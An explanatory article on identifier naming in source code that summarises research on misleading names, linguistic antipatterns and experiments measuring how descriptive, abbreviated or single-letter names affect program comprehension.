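# Identifier Names in AI-Written Code: Naming Quality, Misleading Names and How to Check Them

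## What names do in code and how they can be wrong

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a part of a program, such as a function (a block of instructions that other code can run by name), a variable (a place where the program keeps a value), a parameter (a value that a function receives when it runs) or a class (a template for a kind of object, such as a customer or an invoice). Identifiers make up most of the text of a typical program. *Concise and consistent naming* (Deissenboeck and Pizka, 2006) reports that they accounted for 72% of the characters in the source code of Eclipse, a programming environment of 2.7 million lines, and a little over 60% in Sun's Java development kit and the web server Tomcat.

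The wording of this text makes no difference to the computer. The software that translates or runs a program matches each use of a name to its definition, and any label works for that. The two Python functions below behave identically, as long as the database and its operations are renamed to match.

```python
def get_user(id):
    user = database.find(id)
    if user is None:
        user = User(id)
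        database.save(user)
    return user

def f(a):
    b = c.g(a)
    if b is None:
        b = D(a)
        c.h(b)
    return b
```

A behaviour-preserving renaming changes an identifier everywhere it occurs, so that the program runs exactly as before. (Some programs look up their own functions or classes by name while they run, and a careless renaming can break them.) Such a renaming can still make the code much harder for a person to read. Deissenboeck and Pizka note that companies that want to hide how their software works use tools that replace the identifiers with meaningless strings, and that this alone makes the code laborious to understand. Feitelson, in *Reanalysis of Empirical Data on Java Local Variables*, gives the example of a loop that applies a function to every item in a collection. A reader can tell only from the names whether the loop updates students' grades or adds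 a bonus to employees' salaries.

Names also let people avoid reading code. A programmer who sees the call `get_user(42)` will usually not open `get_user` to see what it does, and could not get through a large program by opening every function. The name acts as a beacon, a feature of the code from which a reader infers what a larger piece does. Names are used in the same way by people reviewing pull requests, which are proposed code changes that are checked before being merged into a project, and by coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little human input.

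### Format, information, consistency and truth

People may mean different things when they call a name good. Some mean its format. Java programmers join words with capitals, as in `getUser` (camelCase), and Python programmers use underscores, as in `get_user` (snake_case). A linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules without running it, can enforce such conventions. Teams also put them in style guides and in instruction files, which are text files in the project, such as AGENTS.md, with directions for coding agents. Format rules make it easier to pick out the words in a name but do little to make its meaning clear. Høst and Østvold (2009) make this complaint about the official Java conventions in *Debugging Method Names*. Wong, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks*, discuss a Python function called `gamesearch`, which reports whether a text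 mentions video games. Adding an underscore would make the name follow Python's rules, but the reader would be just as unsure that the function answers a yes-or-no question.

Names also differ in how much information they give. A descriptive name describes what the thing is or does. For example, a reader can learn from `endIndexExclusive` that the variable marks the end of a range and that the range stops just before it. Deissenboeck and Pizka take a function called `p`, from an undergraduate exam, and improve its name in steps. `transformation` rules out many possibilities, such as printing, but is still too broad. With `permutation`, the reader only has to check how the code permutes, which is easy. Even very small words can add information. In *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names*, Newman, Peruma and colleagues (2025) point to the "all" in `find_all_textures`, which indicates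 that the function finds the whole set, and the "if" in `warn_if_error`, which indicates that the warning is conditional.

Deissenboeck and Pizka call a program's names consistent when each concept has exactly one name and each name stands for exactly one concept. Projects drift from this easily. In a 13,000-line tool built by their students, Deissenboeck and Pizka found eight identifiers for two concepts, an absolute position in all the code the tool was analysing and a relative position within a single file. The identifiers were `x`, `pos`, `apos`, `abspos`, `relpos`, `absolutePosition`, `relativePosition` and `position`.

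Then there is whether the name is true of the code. Deissenboeck and Pizka have a definition for this too. Suppose a piece of code *p* implements a concept *c*, write n(*c*) for the name of that concept, and write i(*p*) for the identifier that the programmer gave the code. Then:

- i(*p*) is correct if it equals n(*c*′), where *c*′ is either *c* itself or a more general concept;
- i(*p*) is concise if it equals n(*c*).

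So `permutation` is correct and concise, `transformation` is only correct, and `load` would be neither. "Concise" here means that the name fits the concept exactly, whatever its length, so a concise name is true by definition. It is more useful to treat specificity and truth separately, because a name can be specific and false. Specific names are also more likely to be false. `process_data` is true of almost any function, whereas `endIndexExclusive` becomes false as soon as somebody includes the last element.

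A name can do well on the other three counts and still be false. Høst and Østvold found a function called `containsField` in AspectJ, an extension of the Java language. The name follows Java's format convention and uses plain English words. Java programmers often use "contains" for functions that return true or false, but this one searches for a field with a given name and returns the field. Høst and Østvold call such a conflict a naming bug. They suggest that a subtle one can do as much harm as a meaningless name, or more, because the programmer is less likely to notice it and may be misled for a long time.

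### Testing get_user claim by claim

The function `get_user(id)` has the same problem. Its name suits Python's format, has a verb and an object, and is consistent with `get_order` and `get_invoice`. Treating the name as a set of claims helps show where it goes wrong. A reader who sees only the line `user = get_user(42)` will probably expect the following.

- The call gives something back. It does.
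- The thing is a single user and not a list. Correct.
- The number 42 determines which user. Correct.
- That user existed before the call. Only sometimes.
- The call leaves the stored data as it was. Again, only sometimes.
- If there is no user 42, the caller will find out, through an empty result or an error. The caller will not: the function makes a user 42, saves it and returns it as if it had always been there.

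*The Programmer's Lexicon, Volume I*, by Høst and Østvold, offers some evidence that these expectations are reasonable. They analysed 1.2 million Java methods (functions that belong to a class) and worked out what programmers conventionally do under each common verb. "Get" was by far the most frequent, opening nearly a third of all method names. Compared with the other verbs among the hundred most common, get-methods often read stored values, and rarely return nothing, change stored values or contain loops. The study counted a change only when a method wrote a value directly into an object or class, so applying the finding to a database record takes a small further step. Still, the convention is clear enough that a reader who expects `get_user` to change nothing is following the habits of most programmers.

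A function can be unusual without having a false name. In the same data, about 69% of the get-methods take no parameters, so `get_user`, which takes one, is somewhat untypical. But the parameter is plainly visible, so it misleads nobody.

Programmers who want this behaviour can use more accurate names. Needham (2010), in *Coding*, describes almost the same function under the name `FindOrCreateUser`. Needham at first thought the name looked wrong, but it described what the team needed. Django, a framework for building websites in Python, has a function called `get_or_create`, which returns the object and a true-or-false value for whether it had to create one. According to a comment in Django's *models.py*, the function "does what it says". Understand Legacy Code's *Is it fine to use "AND" in a function name?* gives the opposite example, a function called `get_response_id` that assigns an identification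 number to a response and saves it to a database. The article argues that a name should make such side effects explicit. The freelance programmer Chris Oldwood likewise says that a single verb should convey differences such as finding versus creating.

One can still defend the name `get_user`, because the caller gets a user whether the function finds one or creates one. If "getting" is the general concept and "getting or creating" is a special case of it, then the name is correct but unspecific under Deissenboeck and Pizka's definition. This defense works for a caller who wants a user to exist and does not mind how. It fails for a caller who wants to know whether user 42 exists, because that caller needs to know whether the function found the user or created it.

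A name-behaviour mismatch is a conflict between what a name implies and what the code does, whether or not it misleads anyone. A name is misleading if it leads a competent reader to expect behaviour the code does not have. In a project where every get-function creates missing records and the whole team knows it, `get_user` has a mismatch but will mislead only new colleagues.

### The catalogue of linguistic antipatterns

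*Linguistic antipatterns* (Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol, 2015) catalogues recurring kinds of conflict, called linguistic antipatterns, between a name, its documentation, its type and its behaviour. The researchers went through files from three Java projects and checked whether the name of each method and variable fitted its type, comment and code. They kept sampling until new examples stopped changing the categories. After some pruning, 17 antipatterns remained in six families, three for methods and three for attributes, which are variables that belong to an object or class.

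The examples below, one per family, are shortened from their material. In Java, the word before a method's name is the type of value it returns: `boolean` for true or false, `int` for a whole number, and `void` if it returns nothing.

```java
int isValid()                        // A: does more than it says
void isValid(Object[] selection, StatusInfo res)
                                     // B: says more than it does
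/* true if "back" is available */
boolean isNavigateForwardEnabled()   // C: does the opposite

Vector target;                       // D: contains more than it says
boolean stats = true;                // E: says more than it contains
/* default exclude pattern */
String INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT          // F: contains the opposite
```

In family A, a method does more than its name suggests. `isValid` sounds as if it returns yes or no, but it returns a number with three possible values. In family B, a method does less than its name suggests. The second `isValid` returns nothing and stores its result in the object `res`, where the caller has to know to look. Family C covers contradictions, here between "forward" in the name and "back" in the comment. The attribute families follow the same scheme. `target` sounds like a single target, but it is a `Vector`, which is a collection, so it may hold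 many. `stats` sounds like a set of statistics but is a single true-or-false value. The name and comment of `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` don't make clear whether the pattern includes things or excludes them.

Some entries are less serious than these. One example for family C is a method called `disable` that returns an object of type `ControlEnableState`. It qualifies because "disable" and "enable" are opposites. But the method does disable something, and the object it returns records what was enabled before, so a reader who trusted the name would not be misled.

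The catalogue's rules would also miss `get_user`. The nearest entry is A.1, a get-method that does more than return a stored value. Its detection rule looks for a getter whose name matches an attribute of the same class, but `get_user` reads from a database. Even with a matching attribute, `get_user` would go undetected, because the rule exempts methods that create a value only when they find none. The exemption makes sense because many programs build an object the first time it is requested, and callers don't need to know. They do need to know if a method adds a permanent record to a database. Only three of the 17 detection rules examine a method's body. The others compare the name with the declared type or the comment, so they can miss a misleading name if the function has the right type and no comment.

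### How common they are and what developers think of them

Arnaoudova and colleagues ran a detector over eleven releases of open-source Java and C++ programs, containing about 130,000 methods and 82,000 attributes. It flagged 10,072 cases, or at most 3% of the methods and 7.5% of the attributes. The shares are much higher when only names that could have had the fault in question are counted.

| Antipattern | Share of relevant names flagged |
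|---|---|
| A.1 Get-method does more than return a stored value | 2.7% |
| A.2 Yes-or-no method name, richer answer | 7.4% |
| A.3 Set-method returns a value | 10.9% |
| A.4 Singular method name, returns a collection | 1.7% |
| B.1 Comment describes a condition that the code lacks | 6.4% |
| B.2 Checking method gives no verdict | 69.3% |
| B.3 Get-method returns nothing | 0.5% |
| B.4 Yes-or-no method name, no answer | 1.2% |
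| B.5 Conversion method returns nothing | 19.3% |
| B.6 Plural method name, does not return a collection | 23.4% |
| C.1 Method name and return type use opposite words | 0.02% |
| C.2 Method and its comment use opposite words | 2.5% |
| D.1 Singular attribute name, holds a collection | 6.0% |
| D.2 Yes-or-no attribute name, other type | 64.3% |
| E.1 Plural attribute name, holds one thing | 69.5% |
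| F.1 Attribute name and type use opposite words | 0.7% |
| F.2 Attribute and its comment use opposite words | 1.2% |

These are counts of cases flagged by a program whose average precision was 72% in earlier checks, so just over a quarter of them may be false alarms. The entries that rely on opposite words in comments are the most doubtful. Peruma, Arnaoudova and Newman (2021), in *IDEAL*, checked a later detector's output by hand and found that only 12% of its C.2 cases and 16% of its F.2 cases were real. The counts also differ a lot between projects. Of the 541 cases of F.1, 528 came from boost, a collection of C++ libraries.

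If more than two thirds of the methods with names like `validate` or `check` don't report whether the check passed, a programmer who expects them to will usually be wrong, and experienced programmers may have stopped expecting it. Such a common mismatch may therefore mislead fewer people than a rare one such as B.3, where the convention holds more than 99% of the time and readers have good reason to rely on it.

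Developers' opinions only partly match this. In a first survey, Arnaoudova and colleagues showed 25 pieces of code to 19 graduate students and 11 professionals who had not worked on the code, without telling them what the study was about. The set contained one example of each antipattern and eight clean examples. 69% rated the antipatterns as poor or very poor practice, while the typical rating for the clean code was "good". More than 80% objected to get-methods that return nothing (B.3), to methods named as questions that return no answer (B.4) and to comments that contradict the name (C.2 and F.2). They objected much less to names that leave something out. Only 36% disliked the get-method that did extra work, 37% the singular method name for a collection and 39% the singular attribute name for one.

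`get_user` belongs to that last group, so perhaps many programmers would accept it. But the get-method in the survey only created a new image object on each call, and the survey didn't include one that adds records to a database. Each figure is also based on just 25 to 30 opinions of a single example.

People can also approve of a name and still be misled by it. Three of the participants who thought the number-returning `isValid` was good practice had misunderstood it, assuming there were two possible answers when there were three.

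In the second survey, fourteen developers from eight projects judged 47 cases from their own software, this time with the definition of the antipattern provided. They rated the practice as poor in 51% of their answers. In 56% they said they would change something, most often the name, and they had removed five of the 47 cases by the time the paper appeared. Developers may be kinder to their own work, but Arnaoudova and colleagues also found that context made some of the names acceptable, since someone who has worked with `stats` for years, for example, knows what it contains.

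### Names that start out wrong and names that become wrong

The text of a program does not reveal how a false name got there. A programmer might have written all six lines of `get_user` in one go and chosen "get" out of habit. Or the function might have begun like this:

```python
def get_user(id):
    return database.find(id)
```

Here the name is true. Months later, somebody wants new visitors to get an account automatically, and the quickest way is to add the account creation to the function's body. The name is now false, but nothing stops working, because the edit didn't change the name or the code that calls the function.

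Both histories seem common, though the numbers are small. Arnaoudova and colleagues asked the developers in the second survey how the antipatterns in code they had written or knew well had come about. The developers attributed eight cases to later changes to code that had once been consistent, and seven to a deliberate choice (presumably they did not think the name wrong). They attributed another five to a lack of thought, and two to reusing code from elsewhere without adapting the names.

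Deissenboeck and Pizka saw a name become wrong in the students' tool mentioned above, which searches programs for duplicated code. The tool originally compared code line by line, so the identifier `line` was accurate. The students then generalised the tool to compare units of varying size, which made `line` wrong, but months later it was still in almost every module, alongside the new name `unit`. This did little harm at first, because everybody could treat the two words as synonyms. Then the students brought back line-by-line comparison as an option. Some variables called `line` now held lines and others held units, and the only way to tell which was to study the code. Within weeks the students had given up on the distinction and used whatever names they liked for either. The clean-up was still unfinished when Deissenboeck and Pizka published their account.

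## How descriptive names affect the speed of understanding

### Guessing and tracing

Programmers can work out what a piece of code does in two ways. In top-down reading, they guess its purpose early, usually from a beacon, and then check the guess against the code. In bottom-up reading, they work out what the individual lines do and piece together the purpose from those. The function below, a Python version of one in Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues' *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, shows the difference.

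```python
def fXX(pn, l):
    pn[0] = pn[1] = False
    for i in range(2, l):
        pn[i] = True
    for p in range(2, l):
        if pn[p]:
            f = p
            while f * p < l:
                pn[f * p] = False
                f += 1
```

A reader who doesn't recognise this function has to trace it. Suppose `l` is 10. The first few lines set positions 0 and 1 of the list `pn` to false and positions 2 to 9 to true. When `p` is 2, the inner loop sets positions 4, 6 and 8 to false, and when `p` is 3, it sets position 9 to false. Positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 stay true, and the reader may then realise that these are the prime numbers.

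The function is much easier to read when `pn` becomes `isPrimeNumber`, `l` becomes `length`, and `p` and `f` become `prime` and `factor`. The reader can guess that the function finds prime numbers and then check a few details, such as whether it rules out 0 and 1 and crosses out the multiples of each prime. This only works for a reader who already knows what prime numbers are.

### Words, abbreviations and single letters

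The experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, first published in 2006, ran online with 128 participants, about a quarter of them students. The researchers took twelve functions of up to 36 lines, half from textbooks and half from production code, and removed the comments. They wrote three versions of each function, using full words, abbreviations such as `isPriNum`, or initials such as `pn` as identifiers. Participants read a function for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers marked the descriptions from 0 to 5.

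The average mark was 3.91 with full words, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.10 with initials. Initials scored significantly lower than the other two, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce, but words and abbreviations did not differ significantly. Results varied a lot between functions, and only three of the twelve showed a significant difference on their own. One of these was the prime-number function, which almost everybody who saw it with full words understood (the average was 4.98). Quicksort, a sorting method that most programmers learn as students, was the only function where initials did not score lowest, presumably because participants recognised the code and didn't need the names.

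These marks measure how well people understood the code, not how quickly. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, timed 72 professional developers as they looked for defects in 15-line C# functions. Each developer worked with names that were words, three-character abbreviations and single letters, each in a different function. They found 0.78 defects per minute with words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, so they were about 20% faster with words. The gain looks smaller in the median times, which were 1 minute 25 seconds with words, 1 minute 39 seconds with abbreviations and 1 minute 40 seconds with letters.

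One of their functions is meant to collect all the curly brackets in a text. It has a list of the characters to look for, called `c` in the single-letter version, and a list for the results, called `d`. By mistake, it adds each bracket it finds to `c` instead of `d`. The line `c.Add(f)` looks wrong only to a reader who remembers what `c` and `d` are for. If the lists were named something like `wanted` and `found`, `wanted.Add(f)` would look suspicious straight away.

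Abbreviations were nearly as good as words in one experiment and no better than letters in the other, possibly because the two experiments abbreviated names differently. Lawrie and colleagues used conventional abbreviations, such as `len` for "length", and where no convention existed they asked a professional programmer to suggest one. Hofmeister and colleagues cut every name to three characters. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points out that this turned "start" into `str`, which programmers normally read as "string". One line of the function containing `str` takes its length, as code might do with a string, but `str` is a list of numbers. Some of the abbreviated names were therefore misleading as well as short.

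*Meaningful Identifier Names*, by Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which Scanniello and Risi had students find and fix faults in programs with either full or abbreviated names. The abbreviations did not hurt the students' performance.

### Single words and longer names

*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether names of two or three words are better still, comparing `input` with `notConverted`, for example, and `parts` with `singleWordParts`. In the study, 88 Java developers with a median age of 23 looked for a defect in 27-line programs, seeing only seven lines at a time. With the longer names, they found the defect 29.5 seconds sooner, which is about 14% less time. They also changed reading direction 24% less often, perhaps because they needed to go back less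 often to check what a name stood for.

This result is barely significant (p = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05). The effect size was 0.27, compared with 0.32 in Hofmeister and colleagues' study. An effect size compares the average difference between two conditions with how much the results vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In Schankin and colleagues' experiment, the names accounted for about 2% of the variation in times, so most of the variation came from other factors, such as differences between the developers and between the programs.

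The same developers also looked for syntax errors, such as missing brackets or semicolons, but the names made no significant difference to this task. Schankin and colleagues report that Hofmeister and colleagues found the same pattern. This suggests that names help specifically with understanding, since a person can spot a missing bracket without knowing what the program is for. The comparison is a little weak because the sample was only large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 four times out of five, and the effect for real defects was smaller than that. However, the measured effect for syntax errors was only 0.09.

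In Schankin and colleagues' experiment, developers with at least seven years of programming experience took 160 seconds with the longer names and 208 with the shorter ones. Less experienced developers saved only about 12 seconds with the longer names, which could easily be chance. The analysis didn't test whether the two groups differed from each other. If experienced programmers do benefit more, it may be because they have more knowledge for a descriptive name to bring to mind, or because they are less used to terse names and find them distracting. Lawrie and colleagues found something like the opposite, in that initials hindered people more if they felt less comfortable with the programming languages. Both findings could be right if beginners need real words but gain little from a second or third word, though neither experiment tested this.

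It is also unclear how much of the gain came from length, because at least one of the longer names was more accurate too. A function that changes only the first letter of a word had the short name `lowercase` and the longer name `lowercaseFirstLetter`.

### When short names are enough

Beniamini and colleagues tested single-letter names on 56 students and found that they did not significantly hurt performance. In the first task, students had to fix a page-long Java function that fills the gaps in a list of web addresses but leaves out the first page. One version used full names throughout, another used single letters for the loop variables and a related variable, and a third used them for both parameters and the most important list.

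| Version | Students who succeeded | Average time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full names | 11 of 17 | 15.5 minutes |
| Letters for loop variables | 13 of 18 | 18.6 minutes |
| Letters for important variables | 18 of 21 | 17.4 minutes |

Beniamini and colleagues point out that failing to show a difference doesn't prove there is none. The odds of success were 3.3 times higher with letters for the important variables than with full names, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 15.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage for letters to a very large advantage. Each of the letter versions kept most of the original names, and the students had read a full explanation of what the function was for, so they didn't have to guess it.

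In a second task, the students tried to work out the purpose of a very short C function, this time with either full names or single letters. Seven of the 26 students given full names succeeded, as did eight of the 28 given single letters. The function manipulates individual bits, which many of the students had not learned to do, and good names could not make up for that.

The students still preferred longer names. In each comparison of two versions of the same code, between 71% and 82% chose the one with longer names. They may have found those versions more pleasant to read, or been repeating what their teachers had told them. Beniamini and colleagues mention that students can lose marks for cryptic identifiers.

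Single-letter names are easiest to defend when the letter has a conventional meaning. In an online survey by Beniamini and colleagues, programmers commonly associated `i`, `j` and `k` with counting through a loop, `s` with a string and `t` with time. They were split on whether `f` meant a function or a floating-point number (a number with a fractional part), and at least half had no association for `h`, `q` or `u`. The prime-number function could therefore keep `i`, but `pn` needs a better name.

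Short names also make more sense for a variable that exists for only a few lines, because the reader can see everything that happens to it. Kernighan and Pike, whom Feitelson quotes in the study of Java variables, think that `n` may be sufficient inside a function and that `numberOfPoints` is overkill. Java programmers seem to work roughly this way. Among the 637,000 variables in that study, single letters made up 33.3% of the names when the variable was available for two lines or fewer, and 5.4% when it was available for more than 40. These figures show what programmers do, but they don't measure how well readers understand the names.

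### Naming the steps of a calculation

Programmers can also add names by splitting a long expression into steps and naming each result. The two functions below, lightly adapted from *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (Cates, Yunik and Feitelson, 2021), both calculate the variance of some numbers, a measure of how far they spread around their average.

```python
def foo(xs):
    return sum((x - sum(xs) / len(xs))**2 for x in xs) / len(xs)

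def foo(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    mean = sum(xs) / n
    return sum((x - mean)**2 for x in xs) / n
```

A third version had the same steps as the second but called the results `tmp1` and `tmp2`. This let the researchers separate the effect of the names from the effect of splitting the expression. They wrote all three versions for each of six mathematical functions, named every function `foo`, and asked 113 people to suggest better names. More than half had worked as programmers for at least three years. A suggested name counted as correct if it showed that the person had understood the code.

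| Function | Correct, unsplit | Change with named steps | Median time, unsplit | Estimated change with named steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 94.7% | −0.8 points | 51 s | +10 s |
| Test for a prime number | 85.7% | +1.1 points | 41 s | −6 s |
| Variance | 64.7% | +3.0 points | 81 s | −17 s |
| Sum of an arithmetic series | 52.8% | +4.4 points | 102 s | −7 s |
| Test for parallel lines | 61.1% | +12.7 points | 123 s | −27 s |
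| Test for a right-angled triangle | 31.0% | +41.8 points | 123 s | −44 s |

Named steps led to more correct answers in five of the six functions. Most of the gains were small, and only the one for the triangle function was significant by itself. Cates and colleagues found a significant improvement when they analysed all six functions together (p = 0.002), but they acknowledge that it came largely from the triangle function.

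The names seem to have mattered more than the splitting. On the parallel lines and the arithmetic series, people did worse when the expression was split using `tmp1` and `tmp2` than when it was left unsplit. In the triangle function, splitting helped even with meaningless names, and meaningful names helped further.

Harder functions gained more, partly because a function that 95% of people understand has little room for improvement. Cates and colleagues also thought their additions to the sorting function were rather artificial. One was a variable called `isGreater`, which held the result of a comparison for use on the next line.

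### The limits of length

Etgar, Friedman and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Information Content and Length on Name Recollection* that long names are harder to remember. In one of their two experiments, 59 people read short C++ functions and then filled in missing variable names from memory. They recalled short names such as `ans` and `sum` exactly in about 79% to 86% of cases, depending on the function, and long informative names such as `numOfUniqElements` in 32% to 40%. However, many of the wrong answers for long names were close, and a short name leaves little room for a partial mistake.

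The meaning of the words also matters. In the other experiment, 131 people saw function names of similar length that were either informative, such as `words_counter`, or vaguer, such as `words_process`. They remembered the informative names better for four of the five functions, and the difference was significant for three. The question described what each function did, which may have hinted at the informative names. Etgar and colleagues avoided this problem in the C++ experiment by showing the code without the name.

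The participants in the C++ experiment also answered questions about the functions. Averaged over the three functions, they answered about 86% correctly with short names, 88% with long informative names and 73% with long vague names such as `selectionOfObjects`. The groups were small, but long vague names look like the worst choice.

Remembering a name exactly may not matter much. Programming editors complete a name after its first few letters. While reading, a person mainly needs to know what a name refers to, and a descriptive name is itself a reminder. Developers in Schankin and colleagues' study scrolled back less often with the longer names, whereas they would be expected to scroll back more often if long names overloaded their memories.

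Some of the evidence against long names is also weaker than it appears. *Variables and variable naming in introductory programming education* (Van der Werf, 2025) cites an experiment by Binkley and colleagues as evidence that overlong names can be hard to remember. Etgar and colleagues object that the experiment used chains of calls, such as `Thread.currentThread().getName()`, and that a chain's length is different from the length of a single name.

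Etgar and colleagues recommend the shortest name that contains the most focused and relevant information. `endIndexExclusive` does well by that standard because a reader cannot safely guess whether the end index is included. `numberOfPoints` is seven letters longer than `npoints`, which Kernighan and Pike call fine, but adds hardly any information.

### Problems with the experiments

To measure how much descriptive names help, researchers must compare them with names that don't help, and these are easy to choose badly. In a review of these experiments, Feitelson advises against random strings and unrelated words such as `superman`, because they distract people. One group swapped letters using a cipher, which can turn `countSameCharsAtSamePosition` into `ecoamKayiEoaikAmKayiEckqmqca`. Readers can hardly tell several such names apart, so comparing them with normal names exaggerates how much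 the normal names help. Feitelson prefers consecutive letters of the alphabet, or names like `num1` and `num2`, which reveal the kind of value but not its purpose. Initials still carry some information, so the `pn` used by Lawrie and colleagues probably helped readers more than the `a` and `b` used by Hofmeister and colleagues.

An experiment may also show no benefit from descriptive names because the names it used were poor. Avidan and Feitelson found real functions whose original names served readers worse than single letters did.

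Participants may also find a defect without relying on the names. One of Schankin and colleagues' programs converts names like `text_in_notation` to `textInNotation`, but it mistakenly calls the lowercasing function instead of the capitalising one. Feitelson notes that the program never calls its capitalising function, and that a correct version would not need the lowercasing one. An attentive reader could find the defect from that alone.

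The choice of what to measure also affects the results. Schankin and colleagues left out anyone who needed more than three attempts or more than ten minutes to find a defect. This makes the times easier to compare, but if short names caused some people to fail, the result leaves out part of the harm. Time and errors can point to different problems. Feitelson describes an experiment by Ajami and colleagues in which loops that counted down took people slightly longer to understand, while loops with an unusual start or end caused more mistakes. Ajami and colleagues suggest that time reflects difficulty and mistakes reflect surprise.

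The choice of functions matters as much as the number of participants. Lawrie and colleagues found significant differences in three of their twelve functions, and most of the difference Cates and colleagues found came from one of their six, so other functions could have given quite different averages. There is some experimental evidence on naming, but almost all of it comes from short pieces of code that participants had to read anyway. *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information*, a March 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, says there is almost no such evidence, which seems too harsh.

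In a large program, names also save time by letting people skip most of the code. None of these experiments measured that saving, and several hid the function's name because it would have given the answer away. Feitelson mentions more realistic studies, including one in which Wilson and colleagues asked graduate students to change programs of about 100,000 lines. Others have proposed hiring professional programmers for days or months.

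## How misleading names cause errors

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson set out to measure how much variable names help readers understand code, and found by accident that some names hinder them. They looked through more than 200 classes in three popular Java libraries (Apache Commons, Google Guava and the Spring Framework) and chose six methods of 15 to 30 lines, with variable names written by the libraries' programmers. They picked methods that work on lists or text so that any Java developer could follow them without special knowledge.

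Nine professional developers took part, all men from one division of an Israeli technology company, with 3 to 20 years of experience. Each sat alone with Avidan, thought aloud and explained what each method was for. They had pen and paper but could not run the code, and `xxx` replaced the method's name. They read some methods with the original variable names and others with every variable renamed to a letter (`a`, `b`, `c` and so on). For the renamed methods, Avidan waited for an answer or until ten minutes had passed, then revealed the names of either the parameters or the local variables (those a method creates for its own use) and asked again. Then he revealed the rest. Time was measured up to the first correct answer, but Avidan never told anyone whether an answer was right.

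| Method | What it does | Original names from the start | Letters at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the first place where any of several texts occurs | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
| `substringsBetween` | Collects the text between opening and closing tags | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
| `repeat` | Repeats a text a given number of times | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
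| `replaceChars` | Swaps individual characters in a text | 4.5–10 min, half of the answers wrong | 8–12 min, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens a text by replacing its middle | One wrong answer, one gave up after 21 min | About as long, all correct |

In the first three methods, the original names saved a significant amount of time. The method `reverse` has a parameter accurately named `endIndexExclusive`. All six developers who started with letters instead of names missed that the range stops before its last index, although a `- 1` in the code was a clue, and they noticed only when Avidan revealed the parameter's name. One said he had seen the `- 1` from the start but had not treated it correctly.

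### Two readings of replaceChars

The function below is a shortened Python version of `replaceChars`.

```python
def xxx(text, searchChars, replaceChars):
    result = ""
    for ch in text:
        index = searchChars.find(ch)
        if index == -1:
            result += ch
        elif index < len(replaceChars):
            result += replaceChars[index]
    return result
```

Suppose the text is "hello", `searchChars` is "ho" and `replaceChars` is "jy". The function processes the text one character at a time. The `h` is the first character of "ho", so the function replaces it with `j`, the first character of "jy". It copies `e`, `l` and `l` unchanged because they are not in "ho". The `o` is the second character of "ho", so it becomes `y`, giving "jelly". If `replaceChars` were only "j", the `o` would have no replacement and the function would drop it, giving "jell".

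Two of the four developers who had the original names from the start wrongly thought that the function replaces one piece of text with another. If it did, it would return "hello" unchanged, because "hello" does not contain "ho". Three of the four said in the first few minutes that the parameters made the purpose fairly clear and that they only had to verify it. One changed his mind as he read on, and the other two did not. All the developers who started with letters in place of the names reached the right answer.

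The line `searchChars.find(ch)` should have alerted them. Code that replaces a piece of text would look for `searchChars` inside `text`, but this line looks for each character of `text` inside `searchChars`. Tracing the function forces a reader to notice the direction of the search, but a reader who only expects a search somewhere in the function sees one and moves on.

The names in this case are more or less accurate. `searchChars` does hold the characters to search for. Avidan and Feitelson suggest that "chars" and "string" can look like synonyms to non-native English speakers, and that the declared type, `String`, made the parameter look like a single piece of text. Some of the developers proposed keeping the name and changing the type to a list of characters. So a name can mislead competent readers even when there is hardly any name-behaviour mismatch, and a checker that compared this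 name's words with the code would probably pass it.

Avidan (2016), in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, also reports a small online survey in which 11 developers explained methods from their headers alone, that is, from the line with the method's name and parameters. Eight of the nine who answered for `replaceChars` described a simple text replacement, even though this time they could see the method's name. Other headers misled people too:

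- `nullToEmpty` returns an empty list if the caller passes no list at all. Five of seven developers thought it replaced missing entries inside a list.
- `addAll` joins a list named `array1` to any number of further lists, which share the name `array2`. Five of eight thought it joined exactly two.
- `removeAll` takes any number of positions under the name `indices`. Everybody understood it, and Avidan credits the plural.

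The survey left out the method bodies, so respondents could not correct a wrong guess by reading the code. But programmers who call a library method often see only its header.

### An integer named targetSting

The other method that went badly, `abbreviateMiddle`, looks like this in shortened form:

```python
def xxx(text, middle, length):
    if length >= len(text) or length < len(middle) + 2:
        return text
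    targetSting = length - len(middle)
    startOffset = targetSting // 2 + targetSting % 2
    endOffset = len(text) - targetSting // 2
    return text[:startOffset] + middle + text[endOffset:]
```

With the text "identifier", the middle ".." and the length 6, `targetSting` is 4. The function keeps two letters from the start and two from the end and returns "id..er". The misspelling is in the original library, but it is the lesser problem. Even `targetString` would suggest a piece of text, when the variable holds the number of characters to keep from the original. Avidan and Feitelson suggest `lengthToCopy`. The parameter `length` is vague rather than misleading, and developers asked "length of what?"

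Of the four developers who had these names from the start, one gave a wrong answer and one gave up. Those who began with letters all succeeded and took about as long.

Something other than the names could have caused the failures. The groups were so small that one or two slower readers could explain why only one group had any. The oddness of the method doesn't explain the difference, because both groups faced it. Everyone had to read the method line by line, and some could not see why anyone would write it.

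### Parameters and local variables

Avidan also asked the developers which names had helped them more, and in 79% of cases they chose the parameter names. In `reverse` and `indexOfAny`, nobody who started with letters in place of names reached the right answer before seeing the parameter names. Avidan and Feitelson suggest that programmers may choose parameter names with more care because other people's code depends on them. They add that parameters appear at the top of a function, where they give the reader a starting point. Readers can also often work out what a local variable means from the line that computes it, so they rely less on its name.

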